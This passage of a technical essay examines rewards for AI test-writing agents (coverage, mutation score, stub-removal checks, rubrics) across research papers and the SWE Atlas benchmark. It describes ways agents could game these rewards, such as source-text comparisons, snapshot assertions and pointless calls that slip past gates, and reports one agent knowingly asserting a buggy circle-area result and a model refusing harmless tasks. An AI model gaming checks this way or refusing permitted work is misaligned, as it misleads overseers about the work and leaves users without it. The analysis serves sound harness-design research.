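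However, the share of tests that ran successfully rose far more, by 298% to 559%. In the pilot study, only about 9% to 18% of the untrained models' tests had run successfully. Fixing broken tests would raise coverage and catch more bugs even if coverage weren't rewarded, and the headline results don't separate this effect from the effect of rewarding coverage. *YATE* (2025) suggests that the effect of fixing tests could be large. Repairing invalid tests, without any training, raised coverage by more than 20% and killed about 20% more mutants than other methods. Information that helped the model's tests compile also mattered more than coverage feedback, which can mislead a model about why its tests aren't reaching the code.

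### Coverage across a repository

Single functions are an easy place to raise coverage, since a test can usually call them directly. TestGenEval is a benchmark for generating tests at the level of a repository, built from SWE-bench projects such as Django and SymPy, where the code under test depends on other modules. Huang and colleagues used its Lite version to compare four variants of a small Qwen model:

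| Variant | Statement coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| Plain GRPO | 22.9% | 13.6% |
| MIST-RL | 17.1% | 18.4% |
| Ockhamareto | 23.2% | 23.1% |

Statement coverage is close to line coverage. All three trained variants had a reward based on mutants, so the table doesn't show what a coverage reward would do. It does show that coverage is a poor guide to how many faults the tests catch. Plain GRPO and Ockhamareto ran almost the same share of the code, but Ockhamareto caught 70% more faults. Compared with the untrained model, plain GRPO covered more code but caught fewer faults, while MIST-RL covered less code but caught more faults. The comparison includes only tasks where every variant wrote at least one passing test, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole benchmark.

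### Coverage as a guide

Coverage shows which code is untested more reliably than it shows which code is well tested. If no test runs a line, the tests can't catch a fault in it by running the code. A list of unexecuted lines is therefore a useful guide to what to test next, even if running them adds nothing to the reward.

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao et al., 2026) uses coverage this way to build tasks in which an agent must recreate an existing program. It splits each program into modules and assigns a test-writing agent to each. After every round, each test-writing agent receives a short list of files with their unexecuted lines. Partly covered files come first, because the existing tests already show that the code is reachable. The agent stops at 80% coverage of its module, or earlier if it runs out of rounds or stops making progress.

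In one example from COLMAP, a program that builds 3D models from photographs, the report pointed to a file with 375 unexecuted lines. The agent found a single input that reached most of them, and coverage of the module rose from 30% to 43%. Across 1,648 programs, the final tests covered 73% of the code on average, with a median of 82%. Yang and colleagues don't compare this with a run that had no coverage feedback, so their results don't overturn the negative result from Wang and colleagues' pilot. Compared with the pilot, Yang and colleagues' agents also had a newer model, more rounds and a map of which functions call which.

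However high its coverage, a test enters the final suite only if it passes on the real program, gives the same result when repeated, fails on a dummy program that produces no meaningful output, and satisfies a checker that looks for weak assertions. In one module, none of the first round's tests satisfied the checker, but 98.3% did after repairs.

Even running the tests against the dummy program would not filter out the call-only test. A dummy `ship_fee` would return nothing, so the `is not None` assertion would fail and the test would count as useful. Only a rule against that kind of assertion would remove it.

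### Coverage as a gate

A harness could also keep the fail-to-pass reward but withhold it from tests that never run the changed code. The source-text test would then get no reward, because it has zero change coverage even though it is fail-to-pass.

A reasonable threshold would require the test to run at least one changed line inside a function, whenever the fix changes such a line. Requiring every changed line to run would be too strict, since the developers' own tests average only 72.0% change coverage. Accepting any one changed line would be too lenient. If the fix adds `FREE_FROM = 50` at the top of the file, importing the file can run that line, so a test that only checks for the new name could meet that threshold.

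An agent could still get past this gate by adding a pointless call to `ship_fee(60)` to the source-text test. But the gate is worth having because it takes little compute and catches tests that accidentally miss the relevant code.

### Does checked coverage close the gap?

Checked coverage is an attempt to fix the coverage measure by counting a line only if its result reaches an assertion. A tool finds these lines by starting from each assertion and tracing backwards through the values and decisions that led to it. Schuler and Zeller described checked coverage as an indicator of oracle quality in a 2013 article, which *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) cites in its study of generated tests.

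Consider a test that calls the function and ignores the answer:

```python
def test_no_check():
    ship_fee(60)
    ship_fee(10)
```

A test that runs every line of the code but asserts nothing has 100% line coverage and zero checked coverage. Rewarding checked coverage instead of line coverage would be an improvement for agents, which often print results instead of asserting that they are correct.

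But the call-only test still gets full marks. Its assertions check the fees returned by the two `return` lines, and the `if` decides which of those lines runs, so all three lines influence an assertion, just as they do in the full test. Checked coverage can show that a result reaches an assertion, but not that the assertion would fail if the result were wrong. To find that out, a harness has to make `ship_fee` return a wrong fee and rerun the test.

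## Mutation score as a reward

Mutation testing means breaking a program on purpose and rerunning its tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

### The procedure

1. Choose the mutation operators, which are rules for making small changes, such as replacing `<` with `<=`.
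2. Apply each operator wherever it fits. Every change gives one mutant.
3. Run the tests on the original program, and stop if any of them fail.
4. Run the tests on each mutant.
5. Count the mutants on which at least one test fails, and divide by the number of mutants.

*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a test-writing model by rewarding it for killing mutants. Its six kinds of mutation operator change arithmetic, comparisons, logical connectives, assignments, constants and signs.

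Without the third step, `assert False` would get a perfect score, because it fails on every mutant. *Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis* (2016) gives another reason: if a test already fails on the original, nobody can tell the inserted faults from existing ones. One run on the original isn't quite enough, because a test that fails at random half the time has an even chance of passing that run, and it then "kills" about half of the mutants. Repeating the run a few times catches most tests like this.

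*Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024) describes the two assumptions behind using small faults, such as a changed operator, even though real bugs are often bigger. The first is that programmers tend to write programs that are nearly correct, and the second is that tests that catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. The shop's bug fits the first assumption well, since the whole mistake was a missing `=`.

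Fail-to-pass is mutation testing with a single mutant. The program with the reference fix is the original, and the base state is the mutant. Mutation testing adds more mutants, and it can make them for code that never had a known bug.

### Six mutants of `ship_fee`

The repaired function ships orders of 50 or more free and charges 5 for the rest. Here are six mutants of it, and the tests that kill them:

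| Mutant | Call-only | Source-text | One-case | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` | survives | killed | killed | killed |
| `total == 50` | survives | killed | survives | killed |
| `total >= 51` | survives | killed | killed | killed |
| `return 1` for `return 0` | survives | survives | killed | killed |
| `return 0` for `return 5` | survives | survives | survives | killed |
| `not total >= 50` | survives | survives | killed | killed |
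| **Mutation score** | 0% | 50% | 67% | 100% |

The empty test also scores 0%. The always-failing and snapshot tests fail on the repaired function, so they get no score at all.

The call-only test earned the full reward for coverage but earns nothing for mutation score, because every mutant still returns a number. The one-case and full tests earned the same fail-to-pass reward, but the one-case test has a lower mutation score because it misses the mutant that charges large orders and the mutant that never charges anybody.

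The source-text test is still a problem. It kills the three mutants whose change removes the characters `>= 50`, without ever working out a fee. An agent could push this to 100% by comparing the whole text of the function with a stored copy. (The trick only works if the tool edits the source file. PIT, a Java tool, changes the compiled program instead, and then the text stays the same.)

A test can legitimately score 100% and still miss bugs. The full test checks only three totals, and it catches all six mutants because each gives a wrong result for at least one of those three. It would miss a bug that affects only other totals.

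Easy kills also bring a fairly large reward. The single assertion `ship_fee(60) == 0` kills three of the six mutants but would never have exposed the customer's bug. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) cites earlier findings that suites get significantly better at revealing faults only when their scores are already high, so a reward proportional to the score may give too much credit for killing the first half of the mutants.

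### Mutants that no correct test can kill

One of Zhu and colleagues' operators flips signs. It could turn `return 0` into `return -0`, which is the same integer in Python. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original is called an equivalent mutant, and no correct test can kill it.

It would be nice to detect all such mutants and throw them away, but no program can do this in general. Take any program `p` that needs no input and never raises an error, and put it inside a function:

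```python
def f():
    p()
    return 0
```

Suppose a function runs a program `p` and then returns 0, and a mutant of it returns 1 instead. If `p` finishes, the two versions return different numbers, so the mutant isn't equivalent. If `p` runs forever, neither version returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. A tool that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore work out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

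Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite a range of 4% to 39%. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) calls the share typically negligible. The share depends on the mutation operators and the code, so a team that trains on mutation score would do better to check a sample of its own mutants than to rely on either estimate.

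Equivalent mutants lower the maximum score a test suite can reach. If 6 of a function's 30 mutants are equivalent, a perfect suite scores 80%. Shu and colleagues point out that this can make developers doubt a good test suite.

I think the ceiling does less harm under GRPO than one might expect. All the rollouts in a group face the same mutants, so the equivalent mutants shrink every score by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor. For example, if two suites kill 12 and 24 of the 24 killable mutants, they get the same advantages whether the harness divides by those 24 or by all 30 mutants.

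Equivalent mutants do harm again if the reward has other parts. Huang and colleagues give a weight of 0.2 to the share of tests that pass on the original code and 0.8 to mutation score, so equivalent mutants shrink the mutation part relative to the other. A threshold is worse, because if the harness rewards only scores above 90%, no rollout on this function can get a reward, and the model learns nothing from it.

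A test that kills an equivalent mutant is a bad test, such as one that compares the function's text with a stored copy. A harness can use equivalent mutants to detect such tests. For example, it can add a comment to the function, which certainly doesn't change what the function does, and reject any test that then fails.

For less obvious mutants, Shu and colleagues compared 13 language models with older detectors on 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged mutants that are equivalent (precision) with the share of equivalent mutants that the detector flags (recall). On Java, the language models' average F1 was 75% higher than that of compiler-based methods. The best model was also faster, taking 0.04 seconds against 2.4.

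### When the original program is wrong

So far the mutants have come from the repaired function. Mutation testing is attractive partly because it also works on code with no known bug or fix, but some of that code is wrong.

Suppose the harness starts from the buggy `ship_fee`, with `total > 50`. The one-case and full tests expect an order of 50 to ship free, so they fail on this original and score nothing.

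The snapshot test passes because its expected values are the function's current outputs. The six corresponding mutants have `>= 50`, `== 50`, `> 51`, `return 1` for `return 0`, `return 0` for `return 5`, and a negated condition. The snapshot test kills five of them and misses only `> 51`, because it includes no order greater than 50 but at most 51.

One of those five killed mutants, `total >= 50`, is the developers' fix, so part of the test's reward comes from rejecting the correct program.

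GRPO makes this worse. If one rollout in a group of eight submits the snapshot test and the other seven submit the full test, the snapshot test gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each full test gets about −0.38. The update therefore makes the agent less likely to write the full test, even though only the full test exposes the bug.

Mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the program, not whether their expected results are right. If the original program has a bug, tests that expect the buggy output can still score well.

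If the harness has a reference fix, it can simply apply the fix before making the mutants, and the snapshot test will then fail on the unmutated code. This isn't possible for ordinary public code, but most of what that code does is presumably right, so most expected results copied from it will be right too. I worry more about the habit an agent learns from this reward. Running the function and pasting its output into an assertion is the safest way to write a test that passes on the unmutated code, and such a test often kills plenty of mutants. An agent with that habit will be very bad at finding existing bugs.

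### Showing the model which mutants survived

Mutants can help a language model write tests without any training. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MutGen, which gives a language model the mutants its tests missed and prompts it for more tests.

In one example, a function checks dates, and a mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, so the function wrongly rejects the first of the month. Models tend to test day 0 and days well inside the month, where both versions return the same result. A test of April 1 would expose the mutant. MutGen gives the model the changed line and indicates whether any existing test reaches it.

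They ran MutGen with Llama 3.3 on 204 Java functions and compared it with plain prompting and with EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests with high coverage:

| | Line coverage, HumanEval-Java | Mutation score, HumanEval-Java | Line coverage, LeetCode-Java | Mutation score, LeetCode-Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 95.6% | 69.5% | 99.0% | 58.9% |
| Plain prompting | 96.2% | 77.9% | 96.3% | 69.9% |
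| MutGen | 98.3% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 89.1% |

Coverage is close to 100% everywhere, so it hardly separates the three methods. On the LeetCode problems, EvoSuite has the highest coverage and the lowest mutation score. In the most extreme case, a model's tests for one function had 100% line and branch coverage and a mutation score of 4%.

The gap between MutGen and EvoSuite is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Wang, Xu and colleagues left out functions on which both scored 100%. MutGen's results also depend on more than the list of surviving mutants, since it replaces the comments in the code with a short summary and repairs failing tests. When the researchers removed one part at a time, removing the summaries hurt performance the most.

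With four rounds of feedback, MutGen killed 93.3% of the mutants on HumanEval-Java and 94.7% on LeetCode-Java. It had more trouble with mutants that delete a call to a function that returns nothing. On HumanEval-Java it killed 69.2% of these, compared with 97.5% of mutants that negate a condition. The effects of such a call may not show up in the output, so the model has to work out where to look for them.

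The repair step has the snapshot problem built in. If the code returns a different value from the one a test expects, the prompt instructs the model to replace the expected value with the returned one. It also instructs the model to change a failing `assertTrue` to `assertFalse`. The one-case test on the buggy `ship_fee` correctly expects a fee of 0 but gets 5. The repair would make it expect 5, so the test would pass on the buggy code and fail once the bug was fixed.

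Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the original code is correct. That's reasonable when the aim is to protect working code from later changes, but I wouldn't use the same repair step in a bug-reproduction task.

### Mutants written by a language model

Rules such as "replace `<` with `<=`" produce mutants that don't look much like the mistakes people make. A language model can write more realistic mutants, but it also produces more useless ones.

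*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared mutants written by language models with rule-based ones on 851 real Java bugs. Among other things, the study checked whether the tests that expose a real bug also catch mutants of the same code. The detection rate was 76.5% for the language models' mutants and 44.2% for the rule-based ones.

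The junk is easiest to see by comparing GPT-4o with Major, a rule-based tool:

| | Major | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants that compile | 97.6% | 76.4% |
| Duplicates | 0% | 7.8% |
| Equivalent mutants | 2.0% | 3.1% |

A harness can discard mutants that don't compile. Duplicates are worth removing too, because otherwise a test gets paid twice for catching one fault.

Meta has tried model-written mutants on a large scale. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe ACH, a system for protecting apps against privacy bugs. It works in four stages:

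1. A model reads about an earlier privacy bug and inserts a similar fault into another piece of code.
2. The system keeps the mutant if it compiles and passes all the existing tests, which means that nobody would have caught the fault.
3. A model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. If it isn't, a model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant, and the system runs it on both.

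This gave 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, drawn from 10,795 classes (units of code that group related functions). The system judged 4,660 of the mutants to be non-equivalent and produced tests that killed 571. It failed to kill most of the mutants, but every test it produced caught a fault that the existing tests missed.

Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage. A reward for new coverage would have paid nothing for almost half of them.

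Foster and colleagues also ran the mutants against tests from TestGen-LLM, an earlier Meta system built to increase coverage. TestGen-LLM had produced tests for 32% of the classes, against 5.3% for ACH. After correcting for equivalent mutants that the detector missed, its tests killed only about 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH's killed about 15%. Wider coverage therefore didn't lead to more kills, but the comparison favours ACH, which wrote each test to kill a particular mutant. Also, 70% of the mutants that TestGen-LLM missed were in classes for which it had no tests.

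Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed for usefulness, although they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. They were willing to accept a test for a tricky corner case even if it had nothing to do with privacy.

ACH produced many equivalent mutants. A quarter of the 9,095 were textually identical to the original, and people judged 36% of a sample of 381 others to be equivalent. Many of these differed from the original only by a comment, and some comments described a bug that wasn't there. These mutants caused errors in the detector, which found only 47% of the equivalent mutants, with a precision of 79%. Once the system automatically stripped added comments and removed identical copies, recall rose to 96% and precision to 95%.

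Foster and colleagues don't credit the detector with much insight, because the mutants were easy to judge and the human assessor had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381. They also prefer precision to recall, because missing an equivalent mutant wastes some computing time, while wrongly discarding a mutant may lose a good test. Precision is also preferable in training, because the mutants that look equivalent but aren't are often the ones that separate an excellent test from a good one.

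### What it costs to run

In the worst case, the harness runs every test on every mutant. With 200 mutants, 10 tests and a tenth of a second per test, one rollout takes 200 seconds to score.

There are several ways to bring this down. The harness can record which lines each test executes and skip the mutants whose changed line the test never reaches. It can also stop testing a mutant as soon as one test kills it. Suppose that the three assertions of the full test were separate tests:

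- The check at 50 runs on all six mutants and kills four.
- The check at 49.99 runs on the remaining two and kills one.
- The check at 60 runs on the last one and kills it.

Stopping at the first test that kills each mutant takes 9 runs instead of 18, but the harness then doesn't record which other tests would have killed the same mutants. Stopping early saves no runs on equivalent mutants, because no test kills them and the harness has to run the whole suite.

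Skipping unreached mutants would also usefully cut the source-text test's score from 50% to zero. The test never executes a line of `ship_fee`, so the harness wouldn't run it on any of the six mutants. An agent could get around this by adding a pointless call to the function, as it could with the coverage gate.

Building the mutants before training starts also helps. Huang and colleagues cut the time to score one rollout from about 110 seconds to about 1 this way. They trained for 240 steps with 256 rollouts each, so by my arithmetic this reduced sandbox time from roughly 1,900 hours to 17. Running and scoring tests still took about 60% of the total training time. They also excluded functions with more than 500 mutants from one evaluation to keep it manageable.

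### Predicting the result instead of running the tests

In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, without running anything, whether a new test compiles and runs successfully, raises coverage and kills more mutants. The model reads the source code, the existing tests and the new test.

The 22-billion-parameter version processed all the samples in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days.

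The accuracy is less impressive. The best model, a fine-tuned Qwen with 7 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.69 across the three questions and scored 0.63 on the question about mutants. Random guessing on a balanced yes-or-no question would score about 0.5. On a separate set of newer code, the model's F1 on the mutant question was 0.71 for Java but only 0.58 for Go and 0.59 for Python.

Bruches and colleagues argue that the predictions come close enough to real runs to replace them. They support this by comparing the share of useful tests, meaning tests that work and raise either coverage or the mutation score:

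| Tests written by | Useful when run | Predicted to be useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Go | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-5, Java | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-5, Python | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-5, all three | 36% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three | 8% | 27% |

I don't find this convincing. The overall figures for GPT-5 are close because the predictive model's large underestimate for Go offset its overestimates for Java and Python. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it predicted more than three times as many useful tests as there were.

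Errors like these are tolerable when ranking finished tests but more dangerous in training. If the predictor overrates some kind of test, the agent will write more of that kind, and the predictor will be wrong increasingly often. Its weak spots include tests with missing dependencies, so the agent might even be rewarded for tests that can't run. Bruches and colleagues haven't used their model in reinforcement learning yet, so nobody knows how quickly its errors would increase.

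It would be safer to use the predictor only to discard tests that look very unlikely to kill any mutants, and to reward the rest only after a real run confirms the kills. The agent would sometimes miss a reward because the predictor discarded a good test, but it couldn't earn one by exploiting the predictor's mistakes.

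## Removing the tested code and checking for missing tests

To save compute, a harness can run one drastic mutant instead of hundreds. It deletes the body of the function under test, or replaces it with a stub (a trivial stand-in such as `return 0`), and reruns the tests. Any test that still passes checks little of what the function does.

### Code that nobody would miss

*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives a small Java example of a calculator that starts at 0. Its `add` method (a method is a function that belongs to a class) adds a number to the running value, and its `isEven` method reports whether the value is even. The test adds 6 and asserts that the value is even. It covers every line and branch, but would also pass if `add` did nothing, because 0 is even too. The paper calls `add` pseudo-tested, meaning that tests run it but none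 of them fails when its whole body is removed.

To find such methods, they removed the body of each method that returns nothing. For a method that returns a whole number, they tried two stubs, `return 0` and `return 1`, and counted the method as tested if either stub made a test fail. They added the second stub because a test may happen to expect 0.

In the six projects with unit tests, between 2% and 19% of the methods checked were pseudo-tested. In LittleProxy, whose tests run the whole program, the figure was 71%. Such a test runs many methods but checks only the final output.

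Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects. They found that 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%) were pseudo-tested, with individual projects ranging from 1% to 46%. One reasonable-looking test wrote data to an object that copies it to two outputs, then asserted that the outputs were equal. The test still passed when the write method was emptied, because both outputs were empty. Another test called a comparison method on a list of word pairs but asserted nothing. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they found that the first pair in the list was wrong.

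Small faults can be easier to catch than the deletion of a whole function, so a perfect mutation score on a function doesn't guarantee that the tests would catch its removal. In jsoup, a Java library for HTML, a standard mutation tool made 69 mutants of one method, and the tests killed all of them because every mutant crashed the program. Deleting the method's body caused no crash, and no test failed.

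Removing a method's whole body takes much less compute than ordinary mutation testing. *Descartes* (2018), which presents a tool for this kind of analysis, describes a pseudo-tested method that needed two stubs, while an ordinary mutation tool made 45 mutants. However, removal can't detect subtler gaps in the tests, as *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) points out. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn propose deleting one statement at a time as a compromise.

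Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects, who considered only 30 worth more testing. The others included debugging messages, trivial code and rarely used features. A test-writing task can avoid requiring most such unwanted tests, because the request names the behaviour to test and the harness can remove just the code that implements it.

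### Which stub?

The result of a removal check can depend entirely on what the stub returns. Here are the tests that pass on the repaired `ship_fee`, run against three stubs, where a good test should fail.

| Test | `return None` | `return 0` | `return 5` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | passes | passes | passes |
| Call-only | fails | passes | passes |
| Source-text | fails | fails | fails |
| One-case | fails | passes | fails |
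| Full | fails | fails | fails |

With `return None`, the call-only test fails and so counts as a real test, as it would against the dummy program in *ProgramGym*. With `return 0`, it still passes, so the harness can reject it. But the one-case test also passes, because the only fee it checks is 0.

Replacing the function with a stub that raises an error is an even more lenient check. Any test that calls the stub will fail, even one with no assertions, so a failure shows only that the test runs the code, which coverage would also show.

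Several stubs work better than one. The harness could make one stub for each fee the function really returns, here 0 and 5, and require every test to fail on at least one stub and every stub to make at least one test fail. The call-only test passes on both stubs, so it wouldn't help the agent. The one-case test passes on `return 0`, so it would be acceptable only in a suite with another test that fails on that stub. Python functions needn't declare their return type, but the harness can record the values they return while the tests run on the working code.

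The source-text test fails on all three stubs because deleting the body also deletes the characters `>= 50`. A simple fix is to keep the old body and insert `return 0` above it, so that the old code never runs but its text remains. The source-text test then passes on the stub, which shows that it checks the text rather than the behaviour. A test that compares the function's entire text with a stored copy would still fail on the stub and go undetected, so the harness also needs the added-comment check.

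### SWE Atlas Test Writing

The Scale Labs benchmark combines a removal check with a checklist. Its test-writing part has 90 tasks from 11 open-source repositories written in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. The repositories include mail servers, terminal emulators and storage systems. Software engineers wrote the requests, which describe in general terms the behaviour to test and leave the agent to find the relevant code.

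One task concerns k6, a tool that simulates many users to test how a service performs under heavy traffic. The simulated users share a fixed number of iterations of a job. The agent must write tests for four scenarios: all the iterations finish; one user is slow and the others do more of the work; time runs out and k6 reports the iterations it dropped; and the iterations keep the right numbering when k6 splits the work into segments.

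A submission must pass three checks:

1. The agent lists its tests in a file called a manifest, and a language model judges whether the list matches what the agent actually added. Otherwise an agent could add ten tests and list only the two it was sure of.
2. The harness runs the listed tests on the working code, where all of them must pass. It then swaps in a stub and runs them again, and now all of them must fail.
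3. A language model grades the tests against a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria written by experts. The submission must meet every criterion about which behaviours the tests cover.

The experts write each stub by hand. Scale Labs give `return true` and throwing a "Not implemented" error as examples, which differ a lot in strictness. Scale Labs describe the removal check as a coarse signal that a good suite must pass, and suggest subtler mutations for future work.

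Rubrics also contain optional criteria that don't affect the score, such as whether the tests are in the right directory and reuse the project's helper functions. A test-writing task has 17 criteria on average, including the optional ones.

### Current scores and common failures

In May 2026, Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, put the top test-writing scores in the mid-40s. A copy of the Scale Labs leaderboard from 11 November 2026 includes these results:

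| Model | Agent program | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 67.0% ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.2% ± 5.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 55.6% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.7% ± 5.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 50.7% ± 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 44.4% ± 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36.7% ± 6.6 |

The margins of error of the top two scores overlap, so their order is uncertain. Fable 5's score probably understates its skill, because its security filters made it refuse some harmless tasks and each refusal counted as a failure. Comparisons with older models are also imperfect, because in July Scale Labs changed the dataset to stop agents from looking up the original code, and gave newer models more steps in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent program.

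Few submissions fail the manifest check, more fail the removal check, and the rubric causes the most failures. In experiments Scale Labs published in May, models passed the removal check roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rubric. Siegel calls weak assertions the biggest failure mode, but that fits the removal failures better than the overall figures.

A test can still pass after the code it tests is removed, as an example from the document manager paperless-ngx shows. The function under test processes incoming mail, and the stub replaces its body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 tested a mailbox whose messages had all been read already. It asserted that the function returned 0, that a call counter stayed at 0 and that there were still two messages. These assertions also hold if the function does nothing. The reference tests used unread messages, or told the function to delete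 or move messages, so there was a visible effect to check.

GPT-5.4's test can't detect an empty implementation, but it would catch one that processed old mail again, which is a realistic bug. Scale Labs' conclusion that tests like this can't tell a working implementation from a broken one is therefore too harsh.

The same analysis criticises agents for rarely testing what a function should not do, or what it should leave unchanged. Yet a test that checks only that nothing happened will pass on a stub that does nothing, and a single such test makes the whole submission fail. An agent could avoid this by checking for both a change and the absence of one in the same test. For example, it could put one read and one unread message in the mailbox, then assert that only the unread one changed. But the agent has to learn this quirk of the grading, and separate tests would often be easier to read.

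Scale Labs also found a strong correlation between how many tests a model writes and how often it fails the removal check. Of the models they compared in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 wrote the fewest tests and had the highest score. They take this as evidence that writing precise tests is better than writing many.

Some of the correlation follows from the rule itself, since every extra test is another chance for the submission to fail. If each test independently has a 2% chance of still passing against the stub, a submission of 5 tests fails about 10% of the time and a submission of 20 fails about 33%, even though the tests are equally good.

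### What the rubric adds and what it costs

A removal check can't reveal that a test is missing. Suppose an agent submits one test for `ship_fee`, asserting that an order of 10 costs 5 to deliver. The test passes on the working function and fails when the function body is replaced with `return 0`, so it satisfies the check, but it doesn't test the threshold for free shipping. A rubric could include the criterion "tests that an order of exactly 50 ships free", which this submission would fail.

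Mutants can reveal some of these gaps, but only in code that exists. If the developers forgot to handle negative totals, there is no code for that case to mutate, but an expert can still include that case in the rubric.

A rubric also lets the agent write the tests in its own way. Submissions that passed every check shared only about 10% of their added lines with the experts' reference tests, so a reward for resembling the reference would have penalised most of the good ones.

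The drawback is that a language model has to judge whether a submission meets each criterion. Scale Labs compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with people on 200 criteria from all three parts of SWE Atlas. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In another check, five repeated gradings agreed unanimously on 99.2% of criteria, but those criteria came from tasks that asked questions about code, not from test-writing tasks, and consistent grades aren't necessarily correct.

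Small judging errors add up when a submission must meet every criterion. The k6 task has five mandatory criteria, so if the judge wrongly rejects 3% of the criteria that a submission meets, it will fail about 14% of perfect submissions.

Criteria can also be too strict. One of the five requires the k6 tests to assert the slow user's exact iteration count "using assert.Equal". A test that compared the same number with `require.Equal`, from the same Go library, would be just as good, but a judge that applied the criterion literally would reject it. Three experts reviewed each task, and Scale Labs dropped a criterion only if at least two of them considered it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

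Using rubrics as a training reward also requires somebody to write them, and removal checks are much easier to produce in bulk. Scale Labs also warns that models could overfit to the rubrics' vocabulary, and asks developers to use SWE Atlas only for evaluation.

### Agents compared with human developers

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (November 2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues compared agents' tests with those developers wrote for the same code. They took 240 open-source projects of up to 10,000 lines, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust. They renamed things in the code and deleted most comments to make it harder for models to recall the original tests. Then they removed those tests and told three agents to write new ones without internet access.

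The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Cursor with Grok 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure mutation score, the researchers used up to 120 mutants per project. They also replaced function bodies with stubs and counted the tests that still passed:

| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Mutation score, small projects | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
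| Mutation score, large projects | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Tests that survive stubbing | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Average number of tests | 299 | 162 | 47 | 263 |

All three agents beat the human suites on mutation score overall, but their lead shrank on large projects, where Codex fell slightly behind. The comparison also favours the agents because they had instructions to cover every module's public behaviour, including edge cases, while the developers had presumably stopped writing tests when other work took priority.

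Agents and humans were about equal on stubbing. The agents' average survival rate was 0.5 percentage points lower than the humans', with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points lower to 2.6 points higher. The prompt told the agents not to write tests that assert nothing, so most of the surviving tests probably had less obvious flaws.

Claude Code had both the highest mutation score and the highest share of tests that still passed after the tested code was stubbed out. An agent can raise its mutation score by writing many tests, even if some are useless, because useless tests don't lower the score. They do count towards the share that survives stubbing. A rule like the one in SWE Atlas, where a single surviving test fails the submission, would probably have rejected most of these suites, including the human ones.

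Survival rates were lowest in Python for every author, and highest in Rust for all but Cursor. For Claude Code, they were 10.1% in Python and 15.2% in Rust. The stubs may explain part of this difference. Pasternak and colleagues used `return None` in Python, which is easy to catch. Their C++ and Rust stubs could return a default value such as 0, which is sometimes the right answer.

They examined 675 further runs of Codex and found that in 11% of them, the agent had kept a test with a faulty expected result. In one run, it was testing a geometry library that calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². While reasoning, the agent recognised that the formula was wrong, but it had to produce a passing suite without changing the library, so it asserted that a circle of radius 2 has an area of 8π. If the harness replaces the area function with a stub, this test fails, just as a correct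 test would.

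## Whether coverage and mutation score predict finding real bugs

Coverage, mutation score and the removal check would all reward the test that expects a circle of radius 2 to have an area of 8π, although it protects a bug. One bad test doesn't settle much, though, and there is a reasonable argument for rewarding coverage or mutation score anyway:

1. Tests are worth writing because they find real bugs.
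2. Real bugs with known fixes are scarce.
3. Suites with higher coverage or mutation scores find more real bugs.
4. Trainers should therefore reward coverage or mutation score, which a harness can compute for almost any code.

Tests should find bugs, which involves two different jobs: exposing bugs already in the code and catching bugs introduced later.

Usable real bugs are also scarce. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that the developers of five Java programs had labelled as bug fixes. Excluding cases where the code or tests wouldn't compile left 836. They could reproduce the bug with a test in 437 of these, and in 357 they could also separate the fix from unrelated changes.

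The remaining claim is that coverage and mutation score correlate with finding bugs, and researchers have tested it several times. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that this correlation still holds after training raises the scores.

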